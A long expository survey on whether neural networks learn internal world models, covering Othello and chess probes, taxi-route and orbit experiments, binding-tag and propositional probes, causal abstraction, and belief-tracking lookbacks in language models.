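In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5, on Othello transcripts. After training on the full set of random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time, whether or not it had first been trained on ordinary text. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, they failed in 2.8% to 6.2% of attempts, and in more than a fifth after training on championship games.

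Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could bring the different models' activations into close agreement, which they regard as stronger evidence for a shared board representation than probes provide. But they took the activations from the final layer, just before the models output a move, so some of the agreement may reflect similar predictions rather than similar representations of the board.

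Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the network trained on championship games, so such representations might form only in networks trained on random play. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games. He trained networks on the plain text of 16 million human chess games from the website Lichess, one character at a time. The larger network made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

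Linear probes identified the contents of each square, out of 13 possibilities, with 99.6% accuracy, compared with 74.7% on an untrained network. Karvonen then found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted the vector for that piece on that square. This edit raised the share of the network's moves that were legal on a board without the piece from about 41% to 92%. It also blurred the network's representation of other pawns, so it was less precise than the Othello edits.

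The moves in human games also depend on the players' skill, which the transcript doesn't record. A linear probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from those above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% on an untrained network. Karvonen then subtracted the average activations in weak players' games from those in strong players' games to get a "skill vector". Subtracting this vector from the network's activations cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it barely helped in ordinary games, but raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves.

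A likely explanation is that the random moves resembled those of weak players, so the network predicted more weak moves. The skill probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. The network had therefore learned to estimate the players' skill, a hidden cause of the moves, and to use that estimate, although it was trained only to predict the next character.

### A causal graph over moves

A list of pieces and squares describes the board but not how one move makes another possible. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2025) tried to recover those dependencies from attention, which passes information between tokens in these networks. Several units called attention heads do this in parallel. For each move, every head assigns weights to that move and the moves before it.

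Their method rests on an analogy with a linear structural causal model. If G holds the direct effects of moves on later moves and U the independent noise, the variables X satisfy

X = GX + U, and so X = (I − G)⁻¹U,

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix (I − G)⁻¹ adds up the direct and indirect effects of each move on each later one. Rohekar and colleagues propose that the attention weights in the last layer, suitably rescaled, play the role of this matrix. They compute the correlations it implies and test which moves become independent once others are held fixed. From the results they draw a separate graph for each game and each attention head.

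In one Othello game, black's opening move captured a disc that black later used as the far end of a line. The recovered graph had an arrow from the opening move to the later one. White's first reply captured a disc that the opening move had not affected, so it did not depend on that move, and the graph had no arrow between them.

To see whether such structure matters for play, the team used random legal games to test networks trained on human games of Othello and chess. They scored each graph by how clearly the independence tests separated related moves from unrelated ones. The networks were more likely to produce a legal move when the score was high. For Othello, the difference in score between legal and illegal predictions was statistically significant for games of 15 to 22 moves when the score used all the tests, but at only one game length when it used the raw attention weights. Removing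 the lowest-scoring attention heads also harmed legal play less than removing the highest-scoring ones.

This is weaker evidence than the disc edits. The score measures how distinct a graph is, and a distinct graph can be wrong. Legal play and high scores might also be correlated because both are more common in familiar positions. Removing a whole head shows that the head matters, but doesn't test any particular arrow. Rohekar and colleagues acknowledge that attention captures only associations between tokens, the lowest level of the causal ladder, and that inferring causes from it requires further assumptions. A direct test would remove one arrow and check whether only the moves that depend on it change.

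### A bag of local rules

The main objection to the Othello results is that the network may work out the board using many narrow rules, each handling a small part of it, whereas a person would update the position after each move using one general rule for captures. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* takes its title from this account of narrow rules. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe one such rule that Lin and colleagues found in 2024. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, one neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

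The rule is right when the new disc at A4 captures B4 and C4 between itself and a disc at D4. It is wrong if, for example, the player at A4 captured discs in another direction and D4 belongs to the opponent. Other rules then have to outweigh it. The rule also covers only those squares, so it doesn't apply to the same pattern one column over.

Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron in a layer, they fitted a decision tree that predicts the neuron's activity from at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the sixth of eight, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Many of these neurons respond to a pattern that makes one particular move legal. Silencing the neurons for one pattern lowered the move's probability nearly twice as much when that pattern made the move legal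 as when a different pattern did. The move usually kept a good part of its probability, though, so other mechanisms must contribute. Singh and colleagues cite work by Maar (2025) on circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next and do not fit the description of local rules.

The network also seems to use shortcuts that bypass the board. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than a fully correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so a simpler check may be enough to find them. Flipping a disc on the internal board still worked at that stage, with 0.11 errors against 1.99 without the edit, which suggests that the network was using both the board and the shortcuts.

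Local rules can still compute the board state correctly. They add their results to shared variables for the squares, and later neurons use these variables to find legal moves. The edits change these variables directly, regardless of how the network computed them. The local rules are therefore evidence against the claim that the network has learned Othello's general rule for captures, but much weaker evidence against the claim that it represents the board.

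Othello-GPT's design also makes it difficult for the network to update the board one move at a time. Nanda and colleagues point out that this would need about 60 layers, one for each move, and Othello-GPT has eight. A commenter on *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* thinks it plausible that combining heuristics is close to the best such a network can do.

The drawback is that every missing or badly balanced rule leaves a gap, which average accuracy can hide. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) looked for such gaps in chess networks, some trained on as many as 16 million games. The researchers had each network play on from 1,000 different openings against opponents designed to draw it into illegal moves. For most of the networks, at least one opponent succeeded close to 100% of the time. A network's board representation can thus be accurate in ordinary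 games but unreliable against an opponent looking for its mistakes. The same weakness shows up in tests of whether an implied world, such as a street map, is coherent as a whole.

### What a closed game leaves out

Othello is unusually well suited to learning causal structure from prediction. The moves determine the board exactly, and no hidden common cause links them, as air pressure links the barometer and the storm. Every token also records an action, and in the random games these actions were chosen at random from the legal moves. The training data therefore resemble the log of a large randomised experiment, although the results appear only indirectly, through the moves that become possible later. Most text and video is much less informative about causes. Karvonen's chess games are closer to ordinary data, because people chose the moves for reasons that are not in the transcript.

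Training on a closed game also encourages a network to represent the game's whole state. Othello networks represent even squares that have no effect on the next legal moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) explains this partly by the network computing information it will need for later predictions, and partly by the same weights being used at every position in the sequence. Almost any disc in Othello may matter a few moves later. Tracking the facts about a room in a novel would improve a language model's predictions less, because most of them never affect another word of the text.

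The researchers also knew which variables to look for, because the game's rules list them. Even so, the first team labelled the squares by colour and concluded that the representation was nonlinear. Nobody has a list of the variables for the situations described in general text, or a rulebook that gives the correct result of every edit.

Finally, these experiments barely test whether a network can reuse its board representation for other tasks. Othello-GPT and Karvonen's networks were each trained on a single game. Yuan and Søgaard trained some models on Othello that had already been pretrained on ordinary text, but they tested these models only on Othello moves. A network with a reusable board variable could also use it to identify who is winning, describe the position in words or explain why a move is illegal, and editing one disc would change all of those answers together.

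## Accurate predictions from an incoherent model: street maps and planetary orbits

In the Othello experiments, researchers edited a network's internal representation of the board one square at a time. Researchers can also test a network without looking inside it, by checking whether a single street map or a single law of gravity would make all its predictions correct. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) developed tests of this kind in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, for worlds that a finite automaton can describe. A finite automaton has a limited number of states, a list of possible moves, and a rule that fixes the next state after each legal move. In a city, for example, the intersections are states and the turns are moves.

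### Telling states apart by what can follow them

Researchers usually test such a network by checking whether its top-ranked next move is legal. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the whole automaton if it gets the set of legal next moves exactly right after every sequence. Getting the set nearly right, however, guarantees very little. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

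The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result about automata, suggests a stricter test. If an automaton has no redundant states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and illegal from the other for any two of its states. That sequence may be long, so a test has to check more than the next move.

Suppose a taxi starts at corner A of a one-way street with three corners, A, B and C, and cannot go beyond C. At each step it either goes to the next corner (G) or waits (W). Waiting is legal at every corner, and going is legal only at A and B. A and B therefore allow the same next moves, but the sequence GG is legal only from A.

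Suppose one network treats both moves as legal everywhere but always ranks waiting first. Its top choice is never illegal, so it passes the usual check even though it doesn't track the taxi's position. It fails to distinguish A from B because it accepts GG from both. A second network uses only the last two moves and rules out G if both were G. The sequences WGG and GGW both take the taxi to C, but the network correctly rules out G after WGG and wrongly allows it after GGW, so it treats one corner as two different places depending on how the taxi got there.

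Vafa and colleagues score both kinds of failure. They count the network as accepting a sequence if it gives every move a probability above a threshold, which they set at 1% for the taxi experiment. To test compression, they take two sequences that reach the same state and look for continuations that the network accepts after one but not the other. The pair scores 1 if they find none and 0 if they find any. To test distinction, they take two different states and list the sequences that are legal from the first but become illegal from the second at their last move. Recall is the share of these sequences that the network accepts from the first state and rejects from the second. Precision is the share of the network's own distinguishing sequences that actually distinguish the states. The network that allows everything would score 1 for compression and 0 for distinction recall, so neither score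 is enough by itself.

### Taxi rides through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest paths, a second from "noisy" shortest paths, for which the team randomly altered the street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third from random walks. The team then asked each network for routes between pairs of intersections that had not appeared together in training.

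The top-ranked turn was legal almost 100% of the time for all three networks, and the network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of pairs. To simulate detours, the team replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones, always leaving a valid way to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Compression precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% of turns replaced | Valid routes, 75% of turns replaced |
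|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Replacing one turn in a hundred cut the first network's share of valid routes from 99% to 69%. A forced turn is an intervention on the taxi's position. In the shortest-path data, the taxi is always on an efficient route to its destination, so the network could predict well without learning what to do anywhere else. Its accuracy on ordinary routes was therefore almost no evidence of how well it would perform when a route was changed.

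The team also used an algorithm to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections. The algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a false one only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would have needed flyovers to cross other streets. For comparison, the team added random errors to valid routes at the network's error rate. From these routes, the algorithm drew a map much closer to the real one, so independent random errors do not explain the incoherence.

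### Inside the taxi network

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, nevertheless found a good map in the random-walk network's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many rides and subtracted the overall average to get a characteristic direction. Using these directions, they could identify the taxi's position on new rides with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

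They then edited the position when the taxi was one turn from its destination, subtracting the direction for its true intersection and adding the direction for a different intersection, also one turn away. In 93% of 200 test scenes, the network chose the turn that led to the destination from the new position. It never chose that turn without an edit, and chose it in only 8% of scenes when the edit used random intersections. The network also represents streets. When the researchers inserted an intersection's direction and supplied a legal turn, the direction for the correct next intersection grew the most for 76.6% of streets.

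They trace the illegal turns to how the network stores the map. The directions for thousands of intersections share a small part of the network's activation space, so they overlap. On rides like those in training, the signal for the true position is usually strong enough to prevent errors. It weakens sharply when a ride has already lasted at least 60 turns and the destination is still at least 20 turns away. These conditions hold at 0.1% of positions in training-like rides but 5.4% in the map test. An overlapping intersection can then become the most active, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real position.

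Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection and had the same destination. They decoded the correct intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. They think these pairs fail because the continuations take the network into unfamiliar conditions, not because it treats one intersection as two.

As a check, they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every turn. Compression rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Success also rose, from 63% to 72%, on a harder detour test that forced the network to take its least likely legal turns. Because 28% of those rides still failed, a weak position signal may be only part of the problem, but the fix may also have been incomplete.

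The other two networks have much poorer maps. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on noisy shortest paths. The original finding of incoherence is therefore much better supported for these networks. As with Othello, the network trained on random actions learned more about its world than those trained on purposeful ones.

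### Training for a better map

Longer training probably also helps. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained networks on the random walks for six passes through the data, because performance was still improving after the original study's single pass. With ordinary next-token training, compression was 0.65, and 85% of routes stayed valid when random detours replaced 75% of turns.

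They then added a second objective, predicting the network's own next activations from its current ones and the next turn. Doing this well requires current activations that summarise everything in the past that matters for the future, so the objective encourages the network to produce similar activations for different routes to the same state. Compression rose to 0.71 and validity under detours to 95%.

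Training a network to predict several turns ahead also raised validity under detours to 95%, but compression stayed at 0.64. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, show that this approach can strengthen false links. When they trained a small model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E, predicting two steps ahead also strengthened a link from A to D that was not in the data, because C and D both lead to E. To discourage such shortcuts, they penalise differences between the activations the network predicts for later steps and the actual ones. On small artificial street maps, this raised the similarity of activations for routes with the same destination and next position to 0.38, from 0.22 under next-token training.

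Exact recovery may be too strict a standard. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* notes that examples alone are not enough, in general, to learn to accept every valid sequence and reject every invalid one, a result that goes back to Gold in 1967. A more realistic aim is soundness, which requires only that the network never choose an illegal move.

### Learning a new task from a few examples

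A network's routes show how it performs the task it was trained on, but a world model should also help with new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test this with an inductive bias probe. They fine-tune a network (train it a little further) on a small amount of data from a new task, then examine how it extrapolates to cases that the data do not determine.

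To apply the probe to the one-way street, researchers would give each corner a random label, 0 or 1. They would fine-tune the network on a few routes, each with the label of its final corner, and then have it label new routes. They would repeat this many times with fresh labels. If the network generalises by corner, two routes that end at B should get the same label every time, while a route that ends at A and one that ends at B should get different labels about half the time. One score measures whether the network treats routes that end in the same state alike, and another measures whether it separates different states. For both scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

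Vafa and colleagues ran the probe on a similar world, a line of positions where the possible moves are left, right and stay. Scores were high with two or three positions but fell as the line got longer. With five positions, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for separating different states. In Othello the scores were 0.70 and 0.62, and the network was more likely to confuse two boards if they had the same legal next moves.

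That kind of grouping doesn't show that a more detailed model is missing. Beckmann and colleagues also found it in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar directions, but individual positions could still be decoded. The grouping also made mistakes less harmful, because a turn that was legal at the wrong intersection was often legal at the right one.

The Othello scores are also hard to reconcile with the network's performance on other tasks. A transformer with no training on Othello moves scored 0.71 and 0.84 on the probe, which suggested that training on moves brought no benefit. But when the team fine-tuned both transformers to judge which colour had more discs, the one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on moves had evidently taught the network something reusable about the board that the random-label probe did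 not detect.

### Orbits without gravity

The best-known result from the same paper concerns planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force

F = G m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to cannonballs and tides, so it can be reused where Kepler's ellipses can't.

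Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, using only the positions of the bodies over time. The model predicted orbits in new systems very accurately. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming the planet would stay where it was.

They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, starting with our solar system and the true forces at 1% of the points. It predicted the forces at the other points poorly. Next they fine-tuned it on the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems and applied symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to its predictions. Five samples of the predictions gave five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which contains neither the distance nor the planet's mass. When the team used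 predictions from a simple program with access to the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law in all five samples. The five different formulas are probably the best fits to predictions that follow no simple law, rather than equations that the network computes.

The original orbits contain almost no information about a planet's mass, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a much heavier sun. This could have made the test unfair, but the team limited the problem by including two known forces from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again returned a wrong law, F ∝ m₁e⁻ʳ.

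### Ellipses or forces

Part of the failure may come from how Vafa and colleagues encoded the positions. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that neighbouring bins begin training with unrelated codes, so the network has to learn which bins are close together. In the original network, the best linear readout of a bin's position from its code had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 is perfect. Without an accurate map of space, a network cannot calculate the distance in Newton's law.

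Liu and colleagues trained new networks on plain numerical coordinates. They added noise to the past positions during training, so that the networks learned to tolerate their own small errors. A network given 100 past positions predicted orbits well, but it represented the force only roughly (R² of about 0.9), while it represented the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (about 0.998). The network seems to have followed Kepler's approach of fitting an ellipse to the past positions and continuing along it.

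They then restricted the network to the two most recent positions. For short time steps, Newton's laws give

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(Δt)²,

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t, Δt is the time step and a is the acceleration due to gravity. Two positions are enough if the network can work out a. With this restriction, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse's dimensions fell to about 0.9.

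The network with the longer memory predicted orbits more accurately because fitting an ellipse to many positions averages out the noise. A developer selecting only for accuracy would therefore have chosen the network with the poorer representation of the force. The difference should matter after an intervention, such as a collision that suddenly changes a planet's speed. The force-based network could then predict the new orbit from only two new positions, while the ellipse-fitting network would still be using dozens of positions from the old orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

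Their version of the problem was also easier than the original because every sun had the same mass, so the force per unit of planetary mass depended only on position. With suns of different masses, two positions would not be enough to predict the next, because a planet with the same position and velocity would follow different orbits around a light sun and a heavy one. Their evidence that the network represents forces comes from linear probes, which do not establish that the network uses those representations.

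### From small networks to large pretrained models

The taxi and orbit networks learned from a single kind of data, so results from them may not apply well to models trained on physics textbooks. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa limits the claim to whether such systems have acquired world models "so far", not whether they can.

The two papers contain small tests of general-purpose models. In 2024, the team gave eight language models puzzles about how three people were seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the full arrangement. But its compression score was only 0.21, meaning that when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often treated different further clues as possible. In 2025, the team gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's position at 450 moments and the size of the force at ten of them,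 then asked for the remaining force values. Most of the answers were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the models may have failed because they didn't recognise the problem, not because they hadn't learned the law. Stronger models have since replaced all of those tested.

A network can also contain a good map without using it in a new task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a network on seven geometric tasks involving 5,075 real cities, such as calculating the distance between two of them. The network never received coordinates, but its activations formed a recognisable world map. Park then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic and fine-tuned the network on one task at a time. After fine-tuning on a task about angles, the network could use the new cities in the other tasks too, but after fine-tuning on distances,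 it could use them only for distances. A poor result after fine-tuning may therefore reflect the choice of fine-tuning task, so it is weak evidence that the network has no map.

Large pretrained models can also form a representation without using it reliably. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) gave models with 4 to 27 billion parameters long lists of words generated by a random walk on a hidden grid, with a different word for each square. As the lists grew, the models' activations came to mirror the layout of the grid. The researchers then showed the models pairs of words separated by the same move on the grid, such as two squares in a fixed direction, and asked them to complete a new pair. Accuracy was about 40% on a 4×4 grid. When the prompt stated each word's coordinates, some models exceeded 75%, so trouble learning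 the rule does not fully explain the failure. Leading reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, solved such tasks only some of the time.

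## What language models hold inside about a situation described in text

Most of the networks described so far learned from a single game, map or physical system, but general language models learn from text about almost anything. A prompt can also describe a situation that nobody has written about before. A model that reads "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist." has to track who has which job. If Greg later retrains as a pilot, it has to update his job without changing Laura's. Researchers have looked for the internal variables that track these facts, mainly in open models, whose activations anyone can inspect and edit.

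### Places, relations and propositions

Some of what language models represent about a situation is easy to decode. Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2023 that language models' activations contain structured representations of space and time. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues gave a small Llama 3.2 model prompts such as "The cup is above the table," and linear probes recovered the spatial relation almost perfectly. But the prompts state the relation outright, so a probe could succeed by detecting the word "above".

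The geometry of the activations is a better test. In a map of space, the vector for "diagonally above and right" should be close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Tehenan and colleagues found that these sums were 67 degrees from the actual diagonal vectors on average in the full activations. When they kept only the few directions in which the activations varied most, the angle shrank to 6 degrees. The spatial structure therefore occupies a small part of the activation space, although vectors also line up more easily in fewer dimensions. They also report that adding a relation's vector to the activations steers the model's output, which suggests that the model uses these directions.

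A list of contents is not enough for a scene with two people, because "Greg, Laura, nurse, physicist" doesn't settle who does which job. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, read off whole statements, such as WorksAs(Greg, nurse). They built on an earlier finding that the activations at a name or an attribute are roughly a sum:

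activations = content + binding tag.

If a passage says Greg is a nurse, the model's representations of "Greg" and "nurse" have different contents but matching tags. Linear probes identify the names, countries, occupations and foods in a passage, and a separate measure then pairs each country, occupation or food with the name whose tag matches best.

To find where the model stores the tags, the team took a passage about two people and moved both tags to the midpoint between them, so the model no longer favored the correct answer over the other one. They then calculated which small changes to the activations would make the correct answer likely again. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to hold the tags. Swapping two names' activations within those dimensions made the model swap the two people's attributes.

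The team fitted the probes on template sentences and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. The score was the number of statements on both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number on at least one of them. Each passage contained six facts about two people, so a probe that found every attribute but assigned them to the two people at random would get about three right and score 3/9, or 0.33. The probes scored 0.99 on templates, 0.90 on stories and 0.78 in Spanish. Asking the model directly scored 1.00, 0.98 and 0.78.

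The probes were most useful when the model answered wrongly. When the instruction "Always answer the opposite" preceded the template sentences, asking the model scored 0.49, while the probes still scored 0.99. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to answer questions about Spanish passages wrongly, asking it scored 0 and the probes scored 0.68, although the probes got all six facts right in only 9% of passages. A model can therefore represent most of a passage's facts correctly while its output contradicts them. Gender stereotypes about occupations also affected the probes, but less than they affected the answers, so some of the bias probably enters when the model binds the facts together. All of these passages describe situations that don't change, and in passages with three people the measure did not clearly separate the second person from the third.

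### Testing a causal model of the computation

Swapping binding tags tests one variable, while researchers use causal abstraction to test an account of how a model gets from a passage to an answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares studying a neural network to studying the weather, where many small interacting quantities may together behave like a few large ones, and provides the theory for checking whether they do.

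Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, applied the method to stories about what people believe. In one such story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither person sees what the other does. The question in the prompt is what Carla believes the cup contains, and the correct answer is "coffee". If the question were about Bob's belief instead, the correct answer would be "unknown". The test, simplified, has four steps.

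1. The researchers write down a small causal model. Here it has two variables: the position of the right drink in the story (first or second) and the drink itself. The question and the story determine the position, and the position determines the drink.
2. They choose a place in the network for each variable: a token, a layer and often a subspace, meaning a limited set of directions in the activations. They can learn the subspace from examples. In a method called distributed alignment search, a program rotates the activations and adjusts the rotation until swapping a few of the rotated coordinates changes the output as the causal model predicts. Prakash and colleagues instead trained a filter that selects some of the main directions in which the activations vary.
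3. They carry out an interchange intervention: they run the network on two stories and replace the variable's part of the activations in one run with the same part from the other.
4. They make the same swap in the causal model and compare the two outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs agree.

The swap in the network is

h′ = h + Q(s − h),

where h is the list of activations in the original run, s is the list from the other story, and Q keeps only the part that lies in the chosen subspace.

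Suppose Carla comes first in the other story and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with something else. The question is the same, so the answer is tea and the position is "first". If researchers copy the drink variable into the original run, the causal model predicts "tea". If they copy the position variable, it predicts "beer", because beer is the first drink in the original story. Beer is not the correct answer for either story, so the network could not produce it by carrying over a finished answer.

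### Looking back for the answer

Both predictions held in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. When Prakash and colleagues copied activations at the prompt's final token, the model switched to the equivalent of "beer" if the copied layer was anywhere from 34 to 52, and to "tea" if it was after 56. Between layers 52 and 56, the model evidently uses the position to look up the drink.

They call this mechanism a lookback. The model puts one copy of a marker beside a piece of information and carries another to the later point in the text where that information is needed. Attention matches the two copies and brings the information forward. To answer the question about Carla, the model first matches markers for the character and the container to find the drink's position, then uses that position to retrieve the drink.

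Other swaps showed where the earlier steps happen. In layers 20 to 34, the markers for the characters and containers are at the words that name them, and in layers 33 to 38, copies of these markers are at the words for the drinks.

A further lookback operates when the prompt adds that one character can see what the other does. The researchers copied activations from a story where the character could see into one where the character could not, to change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility worked in layers 10 to 23. Copying those for the question and answer worked only after layer 31. In the layers between, the answer changed only when both sets were copied, as one would expect if the marker had split into two copies that have to match.

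Each experiment used 80 cases built on one story template, all of which the model had answered correctly, so the results describe how it succeeds but not why it sometimes fails. Prakash and colleagues also report the mechanism in two other models and in a separate set of stories. The markers record the order in which the text mentions things, so the model answers a question about a false belief partly by tracking that order. This method is sound, but it differs from representing the scene of two people at a bar.

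### When an alignment comes too easily

High interchange accuracy shows that the network and the causal model respond similarly to matching changes. It doesn't establish where the network represents each variable, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out. The learned map between the two can also perform the computation attributed to the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if researchers allow any reversible map, however complicated, they can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof assumes that the network solves the task, that its activations differ for every input, and that some setting of the activations at each layer would produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then work as a look-up table. It can identify the input from its activations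 and, after a swap, turn the new combination into whichever activations produce the output that the algorithm predicts.

In practice, a causal model can match a network that cannot do the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues used prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". Their causal model had one internal variable, for whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a sufficiently complex nonlinear map, they reached 100% interchange accuracy on language models with random weights. They call this a dilemma because forbidding such maps could make researchers miss variables that a network does encode nonlinearly.

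One reply is to allow only linear maps. These reached nearly perfect accuracy only late in training, at roughly the same time as the model learned to do the task. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable nonlinearly, although small recurrent networks do. But allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode information linearly, and Sutter, Minder and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map may be.

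Another reply is to test the map on inputs that weren't used to fit it. The nonlinear maps passed on new prompts of the same type as the training prompts but failed when the names were different, so new examples of the same type are a weak check. Feng and colleagues found a similar problem with distributed alignment search. On passages about two people, it found subspaces that swapped the two people's attributes. On passages about three people, those subspaces could not swap the attributes of the second and third, but the fifty dimensions found by Feng and colleagues' own method could.

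Even a linear map that passes a held-out test can mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe maps that join two unrelated directions in a network. Suppose that x records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for "man", +1 for "woman"), while y controls the verb, which is plural when y is positive. Both subjects are singular, so y = −1 in both sentences, and x has no effect on the verb. Now describe the same activations with two new coordinates,

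z₁ = x and z₂ = y − 1.5x.

The sentence about the man has z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 0.5. Copy z₁ = 1 from the sentence about the woman, leave z₂ alone and convert back:

y = z₂ + 1.5z₁ = 2.

The verb becomes plural, as if the network had a rule that women take plural verbs. The coordinates created that rule.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a map in Pythia-1B, a small language model, and it worked on held-out sentences. They also found a more plausible false match in Llama-3.1-8B, where a linear map seemed to locate a variable for carrying the one in addition. Copying this variable from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81, and such swaps often succeeded. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions that the map had picked out, addition accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so addition hardly depended on them. Pure rotations, which distributed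 alignment search normally uses, produced such false matches less successfully, but the researchers prove that rotations can also produce them under stricter conditions.

Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in 2024, in which an edit works through a direction that the network normally leaves inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that an edit can involve directions with no effect on the output and still be faithful to the network's computation. Sutter, Yao and colleagues attribute the problem to joining unrelated directions. This suggests two checks. One is to delete the supposed variable and see whether the model still works without it. The other is to plot whether the direction that separates the inputs is also the one that changes the output. Those directions were at right angles in the false variables, but they could line up in a genuine variable for singular and plural subjects.

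These objections do little to weaken the lookback results. Prakash and colleagues got the switches to "beer" and "tea" both when they copied only a learned subspace and when they copied all the activations at the final token. Copying all the activations requires no map, so a map can't have produced the switches.

Several algorithms may fit the evidence equally well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, stress that alignment with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network implements it. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, the evidence identifies a class of explanations rather than a single one.

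Sun and Toneva built 600 networks that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, some by sorting the numbers and some by counting. All were at least 96% accurate, so their outputs barely distinguished the methods. They then scored how hard it was to tell two methods apart from the activations of many networks using each. The score averaged 0.43 between different versions of sorting and 0.01 between sorting and counting. Comparing activations can separate broadly different algorithms, even without a description of either.

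### Objects that move between boxes

Most real situations change. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a task with seven numbered boxes. The prompt lists what is in each box, describes some changes, such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with "Box 1 contains the", which the model has to complete.

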